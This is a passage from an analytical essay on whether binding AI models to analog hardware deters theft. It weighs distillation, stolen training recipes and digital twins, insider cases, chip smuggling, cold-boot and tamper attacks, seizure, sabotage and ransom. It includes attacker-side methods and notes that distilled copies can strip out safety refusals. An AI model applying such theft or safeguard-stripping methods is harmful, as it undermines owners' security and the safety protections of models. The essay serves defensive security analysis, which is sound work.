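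The owner doesn't hold the only copies, either. Customers keep their own records, and a reseller can record everything that passes through its service. Martindale describes the purchase of conversations from third parties as harder to stop than direct attacks. From the owner's side, such a sale can be invisible, since every exchange in it came from a genuine customer with a genuine question. A device with few customers has fewer such leaks, again because access is scarce. (The records and files left over from training the device are a separate problem.)

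### What the copy fails to inherit

A distilled student learns from data the thief selects, so abilities those data don't cover may be missing or weak. The student can match its teacher on common inputs but differ on unusual ones, as the copied image classifiers did on random noise. It also doesn't acquire the analog device's low energy use, which comes from the hardware.

More seriously, the student may lack the teacher's safeguards. The teacher refuses some dangerous requests, but a thief who is collecting solutions has no use for refusals and good reason to leave them out of the student's training data. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts, belong to the owner's service rather than the model, so training on the model's answers can't reproduce them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from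 an industry body, warns that distillers can replicate a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, which it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. It says companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. In OpenAI's experiment, student models learned from programming and defensive work and were then tested on exploiting software weaknesses. This suggests a further problem, that a teacher model answering only harmless requests may still pass on skills a student can use for harm.

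A student model distilled from a device-bound model would also not be tied to any device, so the thief could duplicate, sell or publish it. Copies of the student might answer millions of questions a day on other people's computers, even if the original answered only 8,640 under close supervision.

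## Files and know-how that remain outside the device

A thief who can't use the parameters or learn enough from the outputs may still be able to rebuild the model. The data, code and measurements used to train a device-bound model sit on ordinary computers, where an insider can copy them. Premise (2) is false if these files are enough to reproduce the capability at a price the thief will pay.

### What the owner has to keep

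Besides any master copy or conversation archive, the owner is likely to hold five kinds of material that can be copied. One is a digital twin, a software model of one particular physical device, which some training methods require.

| Material | What it gives a thief | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | A method, hardware and a training run |
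| Training code and settings | The network's architecture and the choices that worked | Data, hardware and a training run |
| Chip designs | A circuit to manufacture | A factory and a training run |
| Calibration records | The errors of one device | That device's parameters |
| Digital twin | Software that imitates one device | That device's parameters |

A device-bound model has no backup, so if the device breaks, the owner has to train another. This gives the owner a strong reason to keep the whole training recipe, including the data, whereas the owner of a digital model could delete the data and still have backups of the model. Anyone who copies the recipe can also train another model.

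Calibration records could be the most valuable of these files for their size. In the two-by-two example, one number, the converter's error, was enough to make the bound parameters portable again. Two such numbers for each of 1,000 columns, at two bytes each, would take 4 kilobytes. The thief would still need the parameters, and drift makes old records less accurate. No published study appears to have measured how much a stolen calibration record helps. An owner could reduce the risk by having the device calibrate itself and never export the results.

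### How physics-aware training uses a twin

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates the gradient, which is how much the network's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. This works for software because the program specifies every operation, but it doesn't work for a physical device. Measuring the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take a million runs for a million parameters.

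Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, get around this with physics-aware training. A computer sends an input and the current parameters to the physical device, and the device produces an output. The computer compares the output with the correct answer, then uses the twin to estimate the gradient and adjusts the parameters. If f_p is what the device computes and f_m is what the twin computes, each step changes the parameters θ as follows:

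$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left(\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial \theta}\right)^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}, \qquad y = f_p(x, \theta)$$

Here L is the error, x the input, y the device's output and η the step size. The real device runs the forward pass (the calculation from input to output), and the twin supplies only the direction of each step.

Suppose the twin of device A wrongly treats the converter as exact. With conductances of 40 and 20 µS, the device reads 5.5 µA instead of the correct 5.0 µA. The twin's slopes are about 9 percent too small but have the correct signs, so training using the device's readings lowers the conductances to about 36.4 and 18.2 µS, where the device reads 5.0 µA. Training on the twin alone would have stopped at 40 and 20 µS, because the twin gives 5.0 µA there.

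Wright and colleagues tried the method on a vibrating metal plate, a transistor circuit and laser pulses passing through a crystal. The optical system learned to recognise seven spoken vowels with 93 percent accuracy, using five layers and about 250 physical parameters (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, an earlier version of the paper). When the team trained the same system entirely on its twin and then loaded the parameters into the hardware, accuracy was only about 40 percent.

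### Does stealing the twin amount to stealing the model?

Physics-aware training leaves two files that a thief could take, the device's digital twin and the list of parameters held by the computer that adjusts them. Running the twin with those parameters would give the thief a digital imitation of the device that works on any computer.

The quality of the imitation depends on the twin's errors. For each element of the output, the typical error was about 1 percent for the metal plate, 1 to 2 percent for the optical system and 5 to 10 percent for the transistor circuit. If the errors in each layer are independent and don't grow, five optical layers with errors of 2 percent give a total error of √5 × 2, or about 4.5 percent, and three electronic layers with errors of 10 percent give about 17 percent. Errors can also grow much faster. In the 2021 version, a toy model's error grows from 0.5 percent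 after one layer to 3 percent after five and about 30 percent after 20.

The team got the 40 percent accuracy by training on the twin and running the result on the device. A thief would do the reverse, running parameters trained on the device on the twin, so the figure doesn't show that the twin is a poor substitute for the device. Wright and colleagues explain that twin-only training accumulates error across layers and, to a larger extent, across the many thousands of training steps. A thief who only runs the model avoids the larger error. The researchers add that a twin can predict a deep network well and still be too inexact to train it. For a shallow network with an accurate twin, stealing both files probably comes close to stealing the model, though the team doesn't report testing this.

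For a deeper network, the imitation might fail at first. In the example above, the twin of device A gives 4.55 instead of 5.0 with the stolen parameters, because those parameters compensate for an error the twin doesn't have. But the thief can continue training the twin on ordinary processors, using labelled examples or recorded answers from the device. Recovery could take little further training, as it did for parameters moved between chips.

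At the extreme, the twin is a master copy. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026), the twin of an optical network matched a simulation of the hardware to within 10⁻¹⁵, so the trained parameters carried over without correction. A fabricated chip would differ more from its twin, but developers have good reason to reduce the difference because doing so would improve training. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), a review of optical hardware, recommends including manufacturing defects, noise and drift in the learned model of the device, which would also make the twin more useful to a thief.

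An owner worried about theft could keep only a crude digital twin of the device. Physics-aware training only needs the twin to supply a gradient within 90 degrees of the true one. In a simulated network of oscillators, it reached 99.1 percent accuracy on handwritten digits even though the twin was wrong by more than 20 percent. Training should take longer as the gradient gets less accurate.

A stolen twin may also be slow. Wright and colleagues estimate that some physical systems run more than a million times faster than a digital simulation of them. At a million times, a calculation that takes the device a millisecond would take the thief about 17 minutes. Crossbars offer less of this protection because an ordinary processor can do their multiplications directly.

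### Training without a twin

Researchers also have reasons unrelated to security for giving up digital twins. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) warns that small errors in a twin can accumulate and destabilise the training of deep networks. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025), Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues estimate that their circuit would need a twin accurate to about 0.1 percent, although manufacturers can struggle to keep transistor properties within 10 percent. Making such a twin would require extensive measurements, which would form a precise description of the device that someone could steal.

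Their circuit learns without one. It consists of 32 adjustable transistors, each controlled by the voltage on a capacitor, and this voltage is the parameter. Two copies of the network share the capacitors. One copy receives only the input, while a second signal pushes the output of the other towards the correct answer. Each transistor then adjusts its own parameter in proportion to

$$(\Delta V^F)^2 - (\Delta V^C)^2$$

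where ΔV^F is the voltage across it in the free copy and ΔV^C the voltage across it in the corrected one. If these are 0.3 and 0.2 volts, the result is 0.05, so the parameter rises and the transistor conducts better, which tends to lower the voltage across it. No computer calculates the update, and nobody has to record the parameters.

Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger circuits of this type in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*. One with 1,247 transistors correctly classified 98 percent of small images of digits. Another, with 13,664 transistors, wrote new sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens. Even this circuit relied on a file, because each token entered it as 16 numbers derived from a digital language model.

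Other methods measure the gradient on the device. Boon, Cassola and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient descent in materia through homodyne gradient extraction*, add a small oscillation to every parameter at once, each at its own frequency. The strength of each frequency in the output shows how much that parameter affects the output. They demonstrated this on a silicon device with eight terminals. *Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform* (2025) describes an optical system that also trains entirely in analog hardware.

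These methods remove the twin and sometimes the list of parameters, but the owner still has the training data, the chip design and the settings that made training succeed. They may even make this recipe easier to reuse. Pandey and colleagues trained three simulated digit-recognition circuits with random manufacturing differences and noisy measurements, and each reached 96.9 percent accuracy. Although learning on the device can bind the parameters tightly to one chip, a thief with the recipe wouldn't need an identical chip, because training adapts to whatever chip the thief has.

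### A finished model or a recipe

A thief can run an ordinary digital model's stolen parameters on rented processors the same day, but using a stolen training recipe requires obtaining hardware, paying for a training run and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Suppose a developer spends $400 million on research, including failed attempts, and $100 million on the final training run. Stealing the parameters gives the thief the result of all $500 million in spending. Stealing the recipe saves the thief up to $400 million, but the thief still has to pay for the run.

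Someone who steals the recipe can train a larger model, leave out the safeguards or apply the same methods to the next generation, while a stolen model goes out of date. Device binding also narrows the gap between the two kinds of theft, because it stops stolen parameters from being immediately useful but doesn't affect the recipe. If every device has to learn from scratch, a thief with the recipe could make the next one for about what it would cost the owner.

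Some parts of the recipe are also much easier to smuggle out than others. Ten trillion tokens of training data, at four bytes each, total 40 terabytes and would take about 11 years to send out at the earlier limit of 10 gigabytes a day. Two thousand pages of technical documents, at 3,000 characters a page, total about 6 megabytes and would take less than a minute.

### What insiders have taken

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department doesn't list any model's parameters among the material. During this period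 Ding was also founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October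 the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four entities connected with the start-up investor MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

Other insiders have targeted hardware designs. According to the US Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, a California engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files from an employer that developed missile-detection sensors, pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, and received 46 months in prison. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports a conspiracy in Arizona to steal semiconductor design data.

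None of these cases involved an analog AI chip, but such a chip's designs and training code could be stolen in the same way. The Ding case is weaker evidence that a thief can use such documents. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The judge upheld the theft conviction but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

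### How much a stolen recipe is worth

Defenders of device binding can object that documents alone don't produce a working machine. Engineers learn by practice which measurements to distrust and why a training run has failed, and may never write this down. An analog chip designed for one factory's memory cells also may not work with another's. A thief might spend years learning the engineering and the manufacturing, and by then the original developer would have a better model.

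A state-backed thief could hire experienced engineers and pay for a production line, but this would be more likely to shorten the delay than remove it, since a new line takes time to work well however much its owner spends. States do try to attract such engineers. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. But the judge found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), so the case doesn't show what a state could do with a stolen recipe.

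A thief may not need the production line. A crossbar network does much the same arithmetic as a digital one, so its architecture, training data and many of its settings should also work on ordinary graphics processors. The resulting model would use more energy, but a thief who wants the capability may accept that. Manufacturing is therefore a serious obstacle mainly to a thief who wants the analog machine's low power use, for example in a drone, or whose target does computations that ordinary processors can't imitate efficiently.

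A lack of tacit skill is harder to overcome, though a thief needs less of it on digital hardware, where many engineers already know how to train large models. A small company with the stolen files might never produce a good model from them. An established AI developer, or a state that can call on one, already has most of the skill and the processors and would mainly lack the particular choices recorded in the files.

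## Stealing or seizing the whole device

A thief who takes the device gets a working model, so device binding protects against this theft only if premise (3) is true and the device is harder to steal than a file. The difficulty of stealing it depends largely on its size and who is watching it.

### Losing a copy and losing the model

If a model works on only one device, stealing that device takes the model away from its owner. Customers stop getting answers, so the owner should notice within minutes. Copying a file is harder to notice because the owner's model keeps running. Linwei Ding, for example, uploaded Google's documents over about eleven months.

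An owner who learns of the theft early can call the police or warn a government. But if the device works without any connection to the company, the company can't disable it remotely the way it can cancel a stolen password.

The thief gets only one working instance, so the device in the earlier example, which takes ten seconds per answer, gives at most 8,640 answers a day. That is too few for a company that wants to sell the model's services, but it may be plenty for an intelligence agency with a few hard problems.

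Device theft is obvious only if somebody is using or watching the device. When one drone in a large fleet fails to return, the owner may assume it crashed. An employee could also take a small device home on a Friday, query it all weekend and return it on Monday. The owner would still have the model and would see no sign of a theft, as with a copied file.

### How many chips a model fills

The number of chips that a model needs is

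$$N = \frac{P \times c}{K}$$

where P is the number of parameters, c the number of cells per parameter and K the number of cells on a chip. The chip in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, which IBM built in 2023, has 34 crossbars of 512 by 2,048 cells, or 35.7 million cells. At two cells per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters fills six chips, and one with a trillion fills about 56,100.

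Real models need more chips than this. IBM's 45-million-parameter speech model should fit on three chips but took five, because the team used four cells per parameter for the most sensitive layers and left some crossbars empty. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would take about 11 chips, and one with a trillion would take about 110,000.

Newer hardware is much denser. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from IBM and the memory manufacturer Micron that bonds a chip of converters and control circuits onto flash memory with dozens of layers of cells. The prototype uses four cells per parameter but still fits about 5 million parameters into each square millimetre, and it holds about 25 million in total. It ran an image classifier with 11 million parameters, which scored 96.0 percent, compared with 96.4 percent in software.

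The table compares the silicon needed, using chip areas from Narayanan and colleagues. The last row shows a digital file at one byte per parameter, stored in flash memory at 30 gigabits per square millimetre, which Wright and colleagues give as roughly the best current density.

| Hardware | 100 million parameters | A trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change chip, 2023 | 6 chips, 8 cm² | 56,100 chips, 7.4 m² |
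| Flash-based analog chip, 2022 | 2 chips, 4 cm² | 12,500 chips, 2.4 m² |
| IBM and Micron prototype, 2026 | 0.2 cm² | 0.2 m² |
| Digital file in ordinary flash memory | 0.0003 cm² | 2.7 cm² |

With the 2023 chip, a trillion-parameter model would be an installation with racks, cooling and guards, and nobody could carry it out unnoticed. A model with 100 million parameters would fit in a drone whichever of these chips it used. Premise (3) is therefore plausible for the large model but doubtful for the small one, and only small device-bound models exist.

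The hardware for the large model may not stay bulky, however. A fifth of a square metre is about three standard silicon wafers, which would fit in a briefcase. Circuit boards, cooling and extra digital circuits would make the system much larger, and nobody has built one yet. But the memory cells take up only about a twentieth of the prototype's estimated area, and the team expects to shrink the rest.

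Wright and colleagues propose an even smaller device, a block of glass whose internal structure computes with light and in which each parameter takes up about one cubic wavelength. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion parameters would fit in a cubic centimetre. The proposal is back-of-the-envelope, but it illustrates how the aims of analog engineers conflict with premise (3). The engineers want large models to run in small, cheap devices, which are easy to carry off.

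The file is easier to move in every row of the table. Even the briefcase takes about 750 times as much silicon as the file, and the file can also be sent over a cable. But a thief has to get access to the file first, and picking up a crashed drone may be easier than that.

### Moving hardware unnoticed

The smuggling of digital AI chips suggests how much hardware can cross borders without permission. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI processor) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all the smuggling.

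Trade records also support this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an indictment unsealed in March 2026 accuses three people of using a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent many to China, including about $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

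When inspectors wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker preparing the replicas, and prosecutors say the pair used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts.

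Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips and assumes that at least half reached China. A trillion-parameter model on IBM's 2023 hardware would need 56,100 chips, so smugglers have probably already moved a comparable number of chips.

Insiders at the manufacturers seem to have helped. Two of the three defendants in the American case worked for the server maker. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as its "central figure". Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports another arrest, that of a California technology company's owner. Apart from Sun's plea, these are accusations.

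But smuggling is only partly comparable to theft. The smugglers bought their servers, so the manufacturer had been paid and no user would notice the machines were missing. Digital chips are also interchangeable, so each one that gets through is useful by itself, whereas a device-bound model spread over 56,100 chips needs nearly all of them. A thief who removed them a few at a time would damage the owner's model from the start, but wouldn't have a working copy until nearly all the chips were out. The smuggling cases therefore suggest that a thief could get a large device across a border, but not that anyone could get it out of its owner's building unnoticed.

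The comparison is closer if the owner has placed the device with a partner or customer abroad, who could then act like the company in Southeast Asia. A replica wouldn't fool an owner who regularly sends the device questions with known answers, but the partner could move the real device and relay the owner's questions to it. Over optical fibre, a move of 2,000 kilometres would add about 20 milliseconds to each answer, which is easy to miss in an exchange that takes ten seconds.

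### Keeping a stolen device running

A thief who takes only the analog chips may not have the whole model. IBM's 2023 chip has no digital processors, so the team connected it to a board with three reprogrammable chips, four laboratory power supplies and an ordinary computer. The computer handled the steps between layers and ran the last layer, which picks the next letter. The five analog chips held 99.9 percent of the parameters but couldn't transcribe speech on their own.

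An owner could deliberately keep a small but essential part of each model on a server elsewhere. The device would then stop working when the owner cut it off, but it would also stop working whenever it lost its connection, which rules this out for many drones and sensors. If the missing part is too small, a thief with some labelled examples could train a replacement for it.

Power is unlikely to be a problem for the thief. The speech system would need an estimated 3.6 watts, including its digital circuits. A trillion-parameter language model needs about two trillion operations per token. The prototype from IBM and Micron performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule, so each token would use about half a joule, and 20 tokens a second would take about 10 watts. This estimate excludes the digital circuits and any power used by thousands of idle crossbars.

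Temperature could matter more, because a model trained in an air-conditioned room may depend on that room's temperature. Thompson's evolved circuit worked reliably over a range of only about 10 °C. The thief could measure the temperature before unplugging the device, or vary it afterwards until the answers improve. Heat during transport could also destroy parameters stored in phase-change cells, since enough heat changes the cells' state.

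A stolen device also loses its owner's recalibration, which corrects for drift. But IBM's speech system went more than a week without recalibration or reprogramming, and its word error rate rose only from 9.5 to 9.9 percent. A thief would get weeks of good answers from a device like this, enough time to work out how to recalibrate it.

A thief who takes the device also gets some of its calibration. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) describes a chip that stores its converters' settings on the chip itself after an initial calibration. Ulmann and colleagues expect analog hardware to need more self-calibration, including devices that keep learning while in use. Self-calibration would keep calibration records away from spies, but not from someone who takes the device.

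### Parameters that vanish without power

An owner could try to make sure that the model doesn't survive the theft. Phase-change and floating-gate cells keep their parameters when the power is off, but some designs store each parameter as charge on a capacitor, as the self-learning circuit of Dillavou and colleagues does. Without power to maintain it, the charge leaks away. If it leaks at a steady relative rate, the voltage after time t is

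$$V(t) = V_0\, e^{-t/\tau}$$

where V₀ is the original voltage and τ is the time in which it falls to 37 percent.

Without power, the stored voltages decay gradually, which affects analog values differently from digital ones. Suppose the decay time constant τ averages one minute and varies by 10 percent from cell to cell. After a minute, the voltages have fallen to about 37 percent of their original values, but a thief can correct for the average loss by multiplying them all by 2.7. The variation between cells leaves an error of about 10 percent, and the corrected values would be good enough to start retraining from. A digital memory that needs at least half the original voltage to register a 1 would have lost most of its 1s after 42 seconds. After five minutes, the analog voltages are below 1 percent of their original values and the error is about 50 percent, so noise would probably hide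 most of what is left.

Cooling slows the leakage of charge. In 2008, a team led by Alex Halderman, then at Princeton University, demonstrated cold-boot attacks on ordinary computer memory, which also stores bits as charge. The team sprayed memory chips with liquid from an upturned can of compressed air, cooling them to about −50 °C, and found that fewer than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. People had assumed that this memory lost its contents as soon as the power went off. The slower decay gave the team time to move the chips to another computer and read out encryption keys. Nobody appears to have tried this on an analog AI chip, but its capacitors should also leak more slowly when cold.

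A thief could also keep the device powered. Forensic investigators already use equipment that transfers a running computer to a battery without switching it off, and a device that needs a few watts could run on a battery for hours.

Storing parameters as charge also creates problems for the owner. Digital memory corrects for leakage by reading each cell many times a second and restoring it to a full 0 or 1. An analog value can't be restored this way, because the cell keeps no record of its original value. The owner therefore has to keep training the device or reload the parameters from a stored copy, which a spy could steal instead of the device. Without such a copy, a power cut that outlasted the backup batteries would destroy the model.

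### Erasing the model when someone opens the case

The sealed modules that protect digital keys hold the key in battery-backed memory and erase it as soon as their sensors detect tampering, so a thief doesn't get the minutes that a cold-boot attack needs. They also have very little to erase, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes.

An analog device would have to destroy the parameters themselves, but this could still be quick. IBM's chip can program one cell at each of the 512 positions along a row at the same time. With four cells per position and 34 crossbars of 512 rows each, overwriting every cell would take 69,632 steps, or about 0.07 seconds at one microsecond per step. Programming a cell accurately takes many pulses, but ruining its value may take only one. Flash memory is easier to wipe because it can erase a whole block of cells at once.

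However, the erasing circuit needs power at the moment of the theft. In IBM's experiments, the team connected a separate 3.0-volt programming supply only while setting the cells. A chip stolen with that supply disconnected couldn't erase anything. The sealed case would therefore need its own store of energy, and sensors that work while the device is switched off. Chips with fixed parameters can't erase them at all, so their owner could only destroy the chip physically. Wright and colleagues mention one such chip, by the startup Taalas, which has a language model with 8 billion parameters built into its circuit at the factory.

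A false alarm costs much more when the model has no backup. If a jolt sets off the sensors in a digital module, the owner can load a new key, but the owner of a device-bound model that cost $100 million to train would lose the model. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each year would mean an average loss of $100,000 a year. Owners would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, which would help a careful thief. An enemy who only wanted to hurt the owner could set off the alarm on purpose.

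### Using the device where it stands

Someone who controls the building doesn't need to move the device. This could be an occupying army, a government that takes over a company or a partner who refuses to give the device back. The device's size then offers no protection, since 56,100 chips in working racks are no harder to use than six. Whoever controls the building may also get the calibration equipment, the training records and staff whom they can pay or threaten.

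A digital model can be safer in this situation. Its owner can keep an encrypted copy and the decryption key in another country. If the owner shuts down the seized servers before the occupiers can stop it, the decrypted parameters disappear from memory and the key server won't release the key again. The occupiers are left with processors and an encrypted file, while the owner's copy runs elsewhere. An analog device with non-volatile cells works again when somebody restores the power. Its owner can require a password, but that is a digital lock on a machine the occupiers control, and the only sure alternative is to destroy the model before they arrive.

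Insiders can do something similar on a smaller scale. An engineer who maintains the device may be able to run queries at night from a terminal that bypasses the billing system. If the engineer could use a tenth of the device's time unnoticed, they could match DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges in less than six months. The owner could detect this by comparing the device's power use with the number of paid queries, because a crossbar uses more power when it computes. Requiring a second person to approve maintenance access would also help.

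### Sabotage and ransom

Depriving the owner of the model may be enough for a rival. Lillis and colleagues note that a commercial competitor or a state might sabotage memristor hardware. If a saboteur wrecks the servers running a digital model, the owner faces an expensive interruption and then loads a backup onto new servers. The owner of a device-bound model has to train it again, which may take months even if the training data and code are safe.

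Sabotage is also easier than theft, because a saboteur doesn't have to carry anything out of the building, keep the device working or understand how it computes. A fire would be enough, or control of the programming circuits for a fraction of a second.

A slower attack could pass for normal ageing. For example, changing every conductance by 0.1 percent a day might look like fast drift. Lillis and colleagues describe attacks on the circuits that monitor a chip's errors and set its accuracy, and stress the need for better ways to tell malicious errors from harmless ones. The owner could keep a set of test questions and a record of how quickly the device normally declines, and investigate when it declines faster.

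Binding also makes ransom more attractive. Suppose an intruder reads out all the conductances and then overwrites them. The stolen list works well only on the device it came from, so the owner would pay the most for it, to avoid paying for another training run. Victims of ordinary ransomware can restore their files from a good backup, but the owner of a device-bound model may not have one.

The owner can get some of the same protection by reading out the conductances first and storing the list offline. If an intruder overwrites the cells, the owner can program the old values back into the same device, with small errors that many models tolerate. A spy could steal the list, but binding makes it less useful to the spy than to the owner. The list doesn't help if someone steals or burns the device.

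To keep the model's abilities after losing the device, the owner needs a second device with the same abilities, kept in another place. Training it from scratch doubles the cost, and any cheaper way to reproduce the first device's abilities would help a thief too. The second device also gives thieves another target, and the owner might take longer to notice the theft of a spare in storage.
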